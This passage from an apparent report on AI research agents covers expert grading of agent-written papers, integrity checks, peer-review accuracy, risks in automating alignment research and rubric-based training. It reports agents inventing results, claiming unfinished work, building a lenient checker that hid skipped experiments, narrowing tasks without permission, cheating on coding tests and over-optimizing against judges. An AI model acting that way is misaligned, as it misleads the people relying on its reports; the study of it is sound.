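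Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failures that no internal signal could work. He also thought the general method was either identical to a published one or part of another. On real shifts, the general method's probability of rating a harmful shift as more alarming than a harmless one fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would get 0.5.

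The persona project fared little better. David Africa, who reviewed it, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful". Its main measure of a trait was the share of words that came from a list associated with that trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the measure could exaggerate how well the method controlled the model's behaviour. These are the two authors' grades:

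| Criterion | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues studied the agents' logs and found that the projects failed partly because the agents had poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. Both agents drew conclusions from hand-picked examples or artificial data. The persona agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours because a quick test gave some basic positive results. The agents' own referee was also too generous, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient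 outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. In the detector project, the agent's referee, and later Nguyen, pointed out that the failure of "six hand-designed statistics" did not show that internal signals had no advantage. A researcher might have designed a stronger test or approached the question differently, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated both as about equally important.

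A third failure was ineffective backtracking. The agents repeated experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its overall approach and started again. They could have given the question to a subagent with no information about the failed attempts, but rarely did. The persona agent did try a new method during its extra day. When a nine-hour experiment showed that the method didn't work, the agent recorded the result and stopped.

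The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their API budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that training on human data leads models to underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models, and the organisers had to tell it to continue each time.

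Finally, the agents increasingly ignored their instructions as the projects went on. Only one of them used the one paid review each had received from the strongest outside tool. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. A long project produces more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold has to condense the earlier history, and instructions can get lost.

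These five failures overlap. An agent that thinks its paper is nearly good enough has little reason to start again or spend more money. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became fixed on an early belief, and the right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A fresh subagent might help an agent that had become fixed on a belief, but it would have the same trouble if the model couldn't think of a better experiment.

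Agents showed a similar lack of ambition in a less formal experiment by AI Village, a project in which models from several companies work together in an online workspace. Agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 had to train a model to be their leader. The instructions, which AI Digest has published, encouraged them to test the leader and keep retraining it until they were happy with it.

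According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the agents began with only 35 training examples and never used more than 89, although fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands. They chose a model with eight billion parameters. On the tenth attempt they got it running in the workspace, but it could only send a chat message. On the third day, the organisers told them to use the most capable model available. The agents trained that model on 22 examples.

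The new leader did go on to direct the building of a working dashboard, and 22 examples may be enough to teach a model a style of giving orders. The agents had met the literal terms of the request with very little effort. This is at best weak support for the findings of the shadow evaluations, because it was a single run without a formal evaluation, and Shoshannah Tekofsky, who wrote about it for AI Village, is also a coauthor of the shadow evaluations.

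### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering in the shadow evaluations. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU hours, repaired their computing environments and sent drafts to outside reviewers by web and email. The OpenClaw fault was the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome.

The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, but the finished papers discussed earlier work only superficially. The detector paper cited 36 sources, compared with 69 in the original, and the persona paper cited 16, compared with 52. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

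One minor result interested Africa. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in many other situations. The persona agent found that training on the style of such answers, without the harmful content, did not have this effect.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which here would mean hiding or misrepresenting evidence to make a paper look stronger. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when experiments failed. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. One agent made a security mistake by saving an access token in its code repository.

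Twelve coauthors made predictions before the runs. Nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, which never happened. Seven expected selective reporting. The logs showed no hidden experiments, but Africa thought the persona agent had made some choices after seeing the results.

The coauthors predicted the overall outcome better. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and seven of them named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause of failure. They also gave a median 60% chance that the agents would meet a more moderate standard, which the survey described as answering the question in a novel and defensible way, or in a way that impressed the reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents' minor findings met this standard, but the agents met it only on a generous reading.

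### Another model and a simpler goal

To check whether the model or scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This time, if the agent stopped before its budgets ran out, another copy of the model reviewed its paper and the agent had to continue.

Sol also failed to make a novel contribution or run large enough experiments. Its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. It managed its money differently but no better, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, so little remained for testing the best one thoroughly or writing the paper. Spending more was not enough to fix the problem. Sol's one improvement on Opus was finding and using data with a real shift. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and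 reported a negative result honestly.

The same research group had better results when it asked an agent to publish an app. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report that the agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent used the older Claude Opus 4.6, also in OpenClaw. The whole project cost about $1,000, but developing the app cost only $25 and took 45 minutes, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

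Publishing the app involved many practical steps that a coding benchmark doesn't cover, such as signing the app so that Apple could verify its origin. The agent still knew what it had to produce, and it would learn from Apple's decision whether it had succeeded. The detector project had no equivalent decision. The agent received plenty of criticism, but it had to work out for itself whether to repair the paper or abandon the idea. The comparison is loose, because a simple app is also much easier to make than a new research method.

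These experiments support the third step of the argument about automated research, that AI systems do such research badly. They also narrow that claim considerably, because the agents could come up with ideas and carry out experiments but failed to recover when their first ideas didn't work. The experiments are weaker evidence for the second step, that the work is far outside the models' training distribution, because the agents knew both subjects well enough to propose what experts had proposed. The agents may have lacked practice at recovering from failure over several days, but nobody measured how much of this their training included.

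The experiments also didn't test the final step of the argument, that bad work wastes more time than the agents' speed saves. Even if agents never learn to lead a project, they could speed up its engineering, although Amdahl's law limits the overall gain if the rest of the project stays slow.

### Objections and replies

With only two papers and five runs, two of them pilots, the study can't establish how often agents fail at research in general. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the failures were consistent across the runs, and that experts need days to do detailed grading. But both papers were meant to represent work at top conferences, and agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity. No one knows how much of the progress at AI companies depends on projects like these, either.

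The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a formal review. This suggests that his own approach may have influenced what he valued. Kirgis and colleagues respond that the papers were so poor that blind review would hardly have mattered. The specific faults support them, since a reader can recognise an overgeneralised conclusion without having written a competing paper. The team has released the reviews but withheld the detector paper and its detailed logs because the original research was not yet public.

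The scaffold may also have held the agents back. The fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The two runs still failed in similar ways, and Sol had similar problems in Codex. But Kirgis and colleagues spent less effort adapting Codex, so the rerun doesn't rule out that a better scaffold would have helped. An outside expert thought stricter controls could solve some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in Nature.

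After the pilots, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, with limited success. It swapped rules without addressing the main problems and made broad changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the research agents made when they drew conclusions from too little data.

The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed to find an answer. This requirement may have pushed the detector agent towards a negative result, but it doesn't explain why the agent gave up on a positive one when it still had most of its time and money.

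The original authors worked for months, and their training runs used far more GPU time than the agents' did. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had to answer only one question from a larger paper, that the original authors had helped set a sufficient budget, and that the agents didn't use all their computing resources. The experts mostly criticized which experiments the agents chose and how they interpreted them, not how many they ran. Kirgis and colleagues therefore doubt that more time would have made much difference.

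They didn't test this with a much longer run, but the extra day didn't seem to help. The detector agent revised its paper and got another "Weak Reject", and the persona agent's last experiment failed. More reasoning effort did help. In the pilots, Opus 4.8 worked on the same questions without extended reasoning, and its literature reviews and writing were much worse. The highest reasoning setting often timed out, so the main runs used the one below it.

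Stronger models might also do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a good reason not to assume that the results for Opus 4.8 apply to newer models, though it doesn't show that Astra can recover from a failed research idea.

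Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They recruited coauthors with different views, published the disagreements and invited critics to join future teams. These measures help guard against bias, but the leaders still chose the task and led the analysis of the logs. Arvind Narayanan, one of the leaders, has said he is "very open" to the agents' limits changing quickly, according to MINT Research.

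### Later experiments

Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Other groups have tried different versions of the test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen of Epoch AI answers "No", based on early evidence from a new evaluation. *Into the Unknown* (2026) also gives agents research directions from researchers who wrote existing papers, but it grades the results against specific criteria that those researchers set.

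*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let agents choose their own questions. Reviewers based on two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave the five resulting papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Gemini judged all five good enough for a workshop, and neither model clearly recommended any for a main conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer considered the main answer partly predictable from the experiment's design. These are only AI opinions, but the shadow evaluations showed a similar combination of careful work and modest ambition.

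A much larger experiment ran for twelve weeks with 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories. People supplied the topics, computers and budgets, while the agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the agents reliably checked results when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

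The experts in the shadow evaluations praised the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled approaches that the experts themselves had tried early on. This praise is compatible with the shortage of new ideas, because an agent can propose a sensible starting point without having the less obvious idea that a project needs once the sensible ones have failed.

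## Finding errors when no test exists

When an agent finishes a research project, someone has to find out whether its paper is right. Unlike a programmer, who can run a test suite, a researcher has to combine several weaker checks, each of which misses some kinds of error.

### Substitutes for a test suite

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 74%. Four kinds of check might show that the claim is wrong:

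- *Controls.* A control is a comparison that differs only in the thing under study. If the new method also trained the model for longer, giving the old method the same extra time might produce the same 74%.
- *Replication.* Repeating the experiment from new random starting points can expose a lucky run, and repeating it with newly written code can expose a bug.
- *Tracing.* Each number in the paper should match a log that the experiment wrote as it ran. Comparing the two exposes copying mistakes, invented results and experiments that nobody ran.
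- *Review.* Other researchers read the paper and look for missing comparisons, earlier work with the same result, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

An experiment can pass replication and tracing and still measure the wrong thing. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives an example from neuroscience. One way of measuring how long cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter gives about 1 millisecond, while most others give about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter attributes the difference to a hidden false assumption, apparently that cells have reabsorbed the neurotransmitter once it has cleared from the gap between them. Finding that error requires thinking about what the experiment measures.

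The available check also depends on the kind of claim. *Kosmos* (2025), which describes an AI system for autonomous discovery, includes instructions for evaluators who judged three kinds of statement. They tried to reproduce claims about data with their own analysis, and they looked up claims about the literature. For interpretations, they judged scientific accuracy from the report alone. Interpretations therefore got the least independent check, although they are often what readers take away from a paper.

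### How false findings accumulate

Even a good reviewer can let through more false findings than true ones. Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidate findings, of which 50 are true, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The reviewer then accepts 45 true findings and 95 false ones. Only 32% of the accepted findings are true, even though the reviewer judges 90% of the candidates correctly, because false candidates outnumber true ones 19 to 1.

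In general, the share of accepted findings that are true is:

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the share of candidates that are true, and s and f are the shares of true and false candidates, respectively, that the reviewer accepts. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. If the agents work ten times as fast and produce 10,000 candidates of the same quality, the reviewer accepts 450 true findings and 950 false ones. Of the accepted findings, 32% are still true, but other researchers could mistakenly build on ten times as many false ones.

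A second reviewer with the same error rates would help a lot if the two made their mistakes independently. About 41 true findings and 10 false ones would pass both, so 81% of the findings that passed would be true. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the same model, it may accept most of the same 95 false findings. Better candidates would also help. If half were true, the original reviewer alone would accept 450 true findings and 50 false ones, so 90% of the accepted findings would be true.

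### Papers that don't match the work

Early research agents often got results wrong in a way that tracing can catch. For *MLR-Bench* (2025), Chen, Xiong and colleagues collected 201 open-ended research tasks from machine-learning workshops. According to *Into the Unknown*, they found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the tasks they gave to coding agents. Some agents described methods they had never implemented or cited papers that nobody could find. These results are from 2025 agents and are a poor guide to current error rates.

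Chen, Xiong and colleagues also compared an AI judge's scores with those of ten human experts. The judge differed from the experts about as much as they differed from one another. This is only mildly reassuring, because experts who disagree a lot set a low standard, and a small comparison can easily miss a real difference.

A judge who reads only the paper can't trace anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested how much this matters. They had three agents write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, at about $9 per paper. The agents were Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

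An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10 and human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, an average of 5.42. A second set of AI reviewers that could open the code and logs gave scores 0.42 to 0.86 points lower, depending on the agent. Those reviewers may have been harsher in general, so access to the files doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop.

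The researchers then inspected every paper and its files themselves:

| Agent | Paper doesn't match the code or results | Fake or incorrect references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The count of mismatches includes papers that merely report a different setting from the one in the code. But Kimi Code also invented results and reported comparisons it had never run. Codex kept its papers accurate partly by keeping its aims modest, often presenting its work as a pilot study.

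Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. More computing power didn't help Codex. Its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when the team moved its GPU projects from a single older chip to eight much faster ones.

### Fifteen questions from working scientists

All those agents are several generations old. *Into the Unknown*, from October 2026, tested newer ones on questions that working scientists wanted answered. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published them. About half had no single number to improve. One, for instance, was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

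Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a full statement of the conditions its own paper had to meet. It had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. The researchers restarted the agent after each session until it judged its work complete, up to a maximum of five restarts.

An AI judge then examined the paper, code and logs for three things:

- *Integrity*: whether the work is honest and every reported number matches the records.
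- *Completeness*: whether the agent handed in everything the instructions required.
- *Sufficiency*: whether the result meets the standard that the scientist set for success.

A submission was valid only if it passed every item on all three. Nine agents made 135 submissions, and none was valid. The judge failed 114 of them on integrity alone. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it hadn't done. Many submissions had more than one of these faults.

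The agents differed enormously, as these counts out of 15 submissions each show:

| Agent | Passed every integrity item | Passed at least 90% of integrity items | Passed at least 90% of sufficiency items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers read the logs of 64 runs to see what went wrong and found three recurring behaviours. The most common, in 58 runs, was lenient self-verification, where an agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched its runs. It then built a completion checker from that program's list instead of its original plan. The checker marked all 41 experiments complete, and Fable 5 kept relying on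 it in later reviews.

In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying another approach. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method had missed its target and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials, then went ahead with the paper. In 21 runs, the agent narrowed the task without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. These counts come from 64 runs in an earlier set of 105 submissions, so they may not describe the newest agents well.

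When the researchers compared different agents on the same question, the longer run met fewer of the scientist's requirements in about two-thirds of comparisons, mainly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. For any one agent, they found no clear relation between how long it worked on a question and how well it did. But harder questions may take longer, which could hide a benefit from spending extra time on a given question.

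The total of zero valid papers overstates how badly the agents did, because a submission had to pass every item. A paper with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent items would pass all 20 only 36% of the time. Astra passed 84% of the items on completeness and sufficiency, which would give it about a 3% chance of passing all 20. Real items aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a strict rule can fail a moderately good paper. The 90% columns are a better guide to how close the agents came.

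Missing or inadequate files and records also account for many failures. The judge found this problem in 128 of the 135 submissions. A scientist might forgive some of those gaps, but the instructions had asked for the files, and some are needed to check the work. If an agent doesn't save a plan before it sees the results, nobody can tell whether it chose its analysis to suit them. In addition, 83 submissions missed scientific targets and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanations.

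A more serious concern is that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the top-scoring contestant. Favouritism can't explain why every submission failed, including Astra's own, but it could have inflated Astra's lead. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those of the scientists, who read anonymised papers by Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison included none of Astra's papers. The judge's verdicts agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, 83% of their criticisms about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality and impact, excluding criticisms its criteria didn't cover. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for the ranking. They did their own checking and also found the fewest mismatches in an OpenAI agent, though a much older one.

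The disagreements about quality show what a list of criteria can miss. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how that research had motivated the new method. The judge saw detailed comparisons with earlier methods in the same paper and rated its use of the literature as substantive.

These results seem to conflict with *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which reports no significant reward hacking by Claude Opus 4.8. The same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its submissions in *Into the Unknown*. The findings most likely differ because the integrity check also fails submissions for careless discrepancies between a paper and its code, whereas reward hacking involves an attempt to mislead. A wrong number causes the same problem for someone who builds on it, whether the error was careless or deliberate.

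### Peer review

Human scientists rely heavily on peer review, but reviewers at AI conferences rarely check every detail of a result. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's main arguments and doesn't expect them to verify every line.

The NeurIPS experiments with two committees also show how inconsistent reviewers' decisions are. In the first experiment, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 64.

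NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with about 78% for random decisions. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Two committees can both believe a result and differ about whether it is interesting, so disagreement isn't always a sign of error. Still, one acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

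The AI Scientist's success at a 2025 workshop is even weaker evidence. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the system's three papers had an average chance, there was a 97% chance that at least one would be accepted. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

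Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard when ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper for the main proceedings. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and respond to the conference's reviewers.

Developers can replace human reviewers with AI ones, which are much faster. Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer and compared its decisions with those of ICLR. On papers from 2025, which its model couldn't have seen in training, the Automated Reviewer and a human committee both scored 66% on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The human committee rejected about half of the good papers, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the bad ones.

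This difference matters a great deal when most papers are bad. The following table applies the formula for accepted findings to each reviewer, again assuming that 5% of candidates are good. For the real reviewers, a "good" paper is one that the conference or another committee accepted:

| Reviewer | Share of good papers accepted | Share of bad papers accepted | Accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
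| Imaginary reviewer in the earlier example | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Human committee at NeurIPS | 48% | 17% | 13% |
| Automated Reviewer | 83% | 52% | 8% |
| Manuscript-only reviewer used by Zhang and colleagues | 76% | 52% | 7% |

Real conferences receive a much larger share of good papers, so their results are better than those in the table. The table is closer to what would happen if agents submitted many weak papers. Its error rates are also rough, because the conference decisions behind them are unreliable.

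Lu and colleagues also found that papers by newer models got higher scores from the same Automated Reviewer, but those scores could reflect better research, better presentation or both. Even an accurate review helps only if the agent can act on it. In the shadow evaluations, for example, self-review never recommended accepting a paper, but the agents didn't fix the main problems.

### Errors in alignment research

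Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers hope to automate much of this work, and some researchers think unnoticed errors would do more damage there than anywhere else.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), compares fields by how people can evaluate work in them. Sometimes they can check whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, there may be no single number, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, and their record of reaching agreement is much worse.

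Much alignment research consists of experiments, but some of it is conceptual, such as combining many kinds of evidence into a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use. If a bug ruins an ordinary training run, the developer can try again, but it may be unable to undo the harm if a flawed safety case leads it to release a dangerous system.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn that AI agents could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the research.

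One reason is that developers train agents on human approval. This training removes the errors that people notice, so the ones that remain are harder to catch. In the earlier example, this would raise the share of false findings that the reviewer accepts. If that share rose from 10% to 30%, only 14% of accepted findings would be true.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to a model that it is being tested for deception.

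Another problem is that results can all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers each report evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The probability is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even if every paper reports its results correctly. Agents that share the same model and training are especially likely to share assumptions.

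Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

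The evidence so far supports only part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These tests show that models produce misleading work, but the testers caught it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but predict that errors will become harder to detect. That prediction is inherently difficult to test.

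Carlsmith is more optimistic. He thinks experimental alignment research should be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other fields. Automated experiments could then help people evaluate conceptual work. For instance, researchers could take a recent result that an AI system hasn't seen and test whether non-experts can reach it with the system's help. He points out that agents only need to match top human experts to be useful, and that their work should be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

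One of the readers who objected in the LessWrong thread argued that companies can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by something objective, such as revenue, while judgements about alignment depend on people who may be wrong. Carlsmith agreed that, for this reason, capabilities research may well be easier to automate.

The commenter with the neurotransmitter example argued that normal science also depends on conceptual insight. Carlsmith replied that researchers could test the explanation once somebody had proposed it, and the commenter answered that testing doesn't help if nobody proposes it. A researcher can usually check an idea that an AI system says is missing from a paper, but can't confirm a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith responded that capabilities research has the same difficulty, for example when a system suggests new model designs but may have overlooked a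 better one. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment is uniquely difficult, but overlooking a better design only slows a developer down, whereas overlooking a flaw in a safety case could be disastrous.

Researchers could at least measure how many errors reviewers miss. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in arguments and testing whether AI helps people find ones they would otherwise miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team uses AI to search for them. Errors that remain after an AI is trained on human approval may be harder to spot than planted ones, so reviewers would probably do worse in practice than in these tests.

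## Turning open-ended research into tasks that can be scored

If an AI reviewer can find mistakes in a finished paper, developers can use its verdicts as a reward when they train the model that writes papers. The main reply to the argument that missing benchmarks hold back automated research is that people can build a verifier where none exists. Researchers have tried using rubrics, judges trained on past papers, the results of real experiments, and judges that improve alongside the agents they grade as verifiers.

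### The generator-verifier gap

A model can learn most from a judge when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap. It is less certain that the gap exists in research, because someone who couldn't design a good experiment may also fail to recognise one.

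A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for training. Suppose 30% of a model's research plans are good, and a judge compares random pairs of plans and picks one from each. If it picks the good plan in 80% of the pairs where only one is good, about 43% of its choices will be good. Training can then make plans like the chosen ones more likely. A judge that picks at random leaves the share at 30%, and one that usually prefers the worse plan lowers it.

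*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides some evidence for the gap, since AI reviews raised many of the faults that the experts later found. These faults are better evidence than the verdicts of the agents' own referee, because a reviewer has to read a paper to find specific faults. The referee never recommended acceptance, but a reviewer that rejected every paper unread would be 95% accurate if 95 of 100 were bad. Such a reviewer would also be useless for training, because a model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt gets the same reward.

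Novelty seems harder to judge. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that AI judges preferred research questions written by models to those behind real papers, especially when they compared the two directly. Human experts preferred the real papers' questions far more often than the AI judges did. *HindSight* (2026) checked 200 AI-generated ideas against papers that appeared later. Ideas that a model judged more novel were less likely to match a later paper (a correlation of −0.29), but a truly original idea is also less likely to match what others publish soon afterwards.

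People don't agree on a standard either. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) paired next steps recommended by the authors of 19 recent machine-learning papers with plausible alternatives from similar papers. Eight models were shown each of 80 pairs in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, where random answers would score 25%. In a small pilot, people who saw each pair once chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Picking the option worded more like the project description would have matched the authors in 80% of pairs, more than any model did. A judge trained to agree with authors might therefore learn to recognise similar wording instead of good directions.

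### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. Scientists set the standards in *Into the Unknown*, but collecting thousands of rubrics that way would be slow. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract rubrics from published papers.

For each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, a model wrote a research goal and a list of requirements for a good plan, and another model cut the list to ten. The model being trained was given only the goal and had to write a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of that model graded the plan using the ten requirements and a summary of the paper's solution. It also checked each part of the plan against general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting money. The reward was the share of requirements the plan met, minus a penalty if the plan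 was too long.

The grader was no more capable than the writer, but it had information that the writer lacked, which created a generator-verifier gap. In a test with a smaller model, this information improved the trained model's plans. They met 29.7% of requirements according to a stronger grader, compared with 20.9% when training used the general guidelines without the paper's own rubric.

Goel and colleagues then had 25 experts spend 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They thought these plans addressed the goals better and tested competing explanations more thoroughly. They considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. According to AI graders, training on medical papers improved machine-learning plans by 15%, so the model probably learned general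 planning habits as well as facts about one field.

However, nobody carried out the plans. When other researchers had experts carry out proposed ideas, ratings of the written ideas were a poor guide to the quality of the finished work. The rubrics also depend on published papers that already answer the questions. A developer can train on thousands of these questions, but can only hope that the skills transfer to unanswered ones.

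### How a model learns to please its judge

Every judge makes mistakes, and a model that trains against the judge for long enough can learn to exploit them. Suppose a judge correctly gives simple plans 5 points and thorough ones 7, but gives 8 to plans padded with impressive, useless detail, which deserve only 6. Training first moves the model from simple plans to thorough ones, so both the score and the quality rise. It then moves the model towards padded plans, so the score rises to 8 while the quality falls to 6. Researchers call this over-optimization.

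Goel and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than the training grader, grade the same plans. Both sets of scores rose at first. After about 120 training steps, the training grader's scores kept rising, but Sonnet 4's no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. On cost and effort, the training grader's scores rose while Sonnet 4's fell.

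The researchers therefore chose the version from step 100 for the human study. The experts still preferred its plans on feasibility in only 36% of comparisons, which supports Sonnet 4's assessment that the plans had become too complicated. The experts' judgments are better evidence of this than a disagreement between two models. AI graders can also make the same mistakes as each other. A panel of three frontier models agreed only modestly with the experts, scoring 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

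Developers can use a stronger model as a judge to decide when to stop training, but a company training the most capable model has no stronger model to use. Goel and colleagues say human experts would have to do the judging instead.

### Learning from citations

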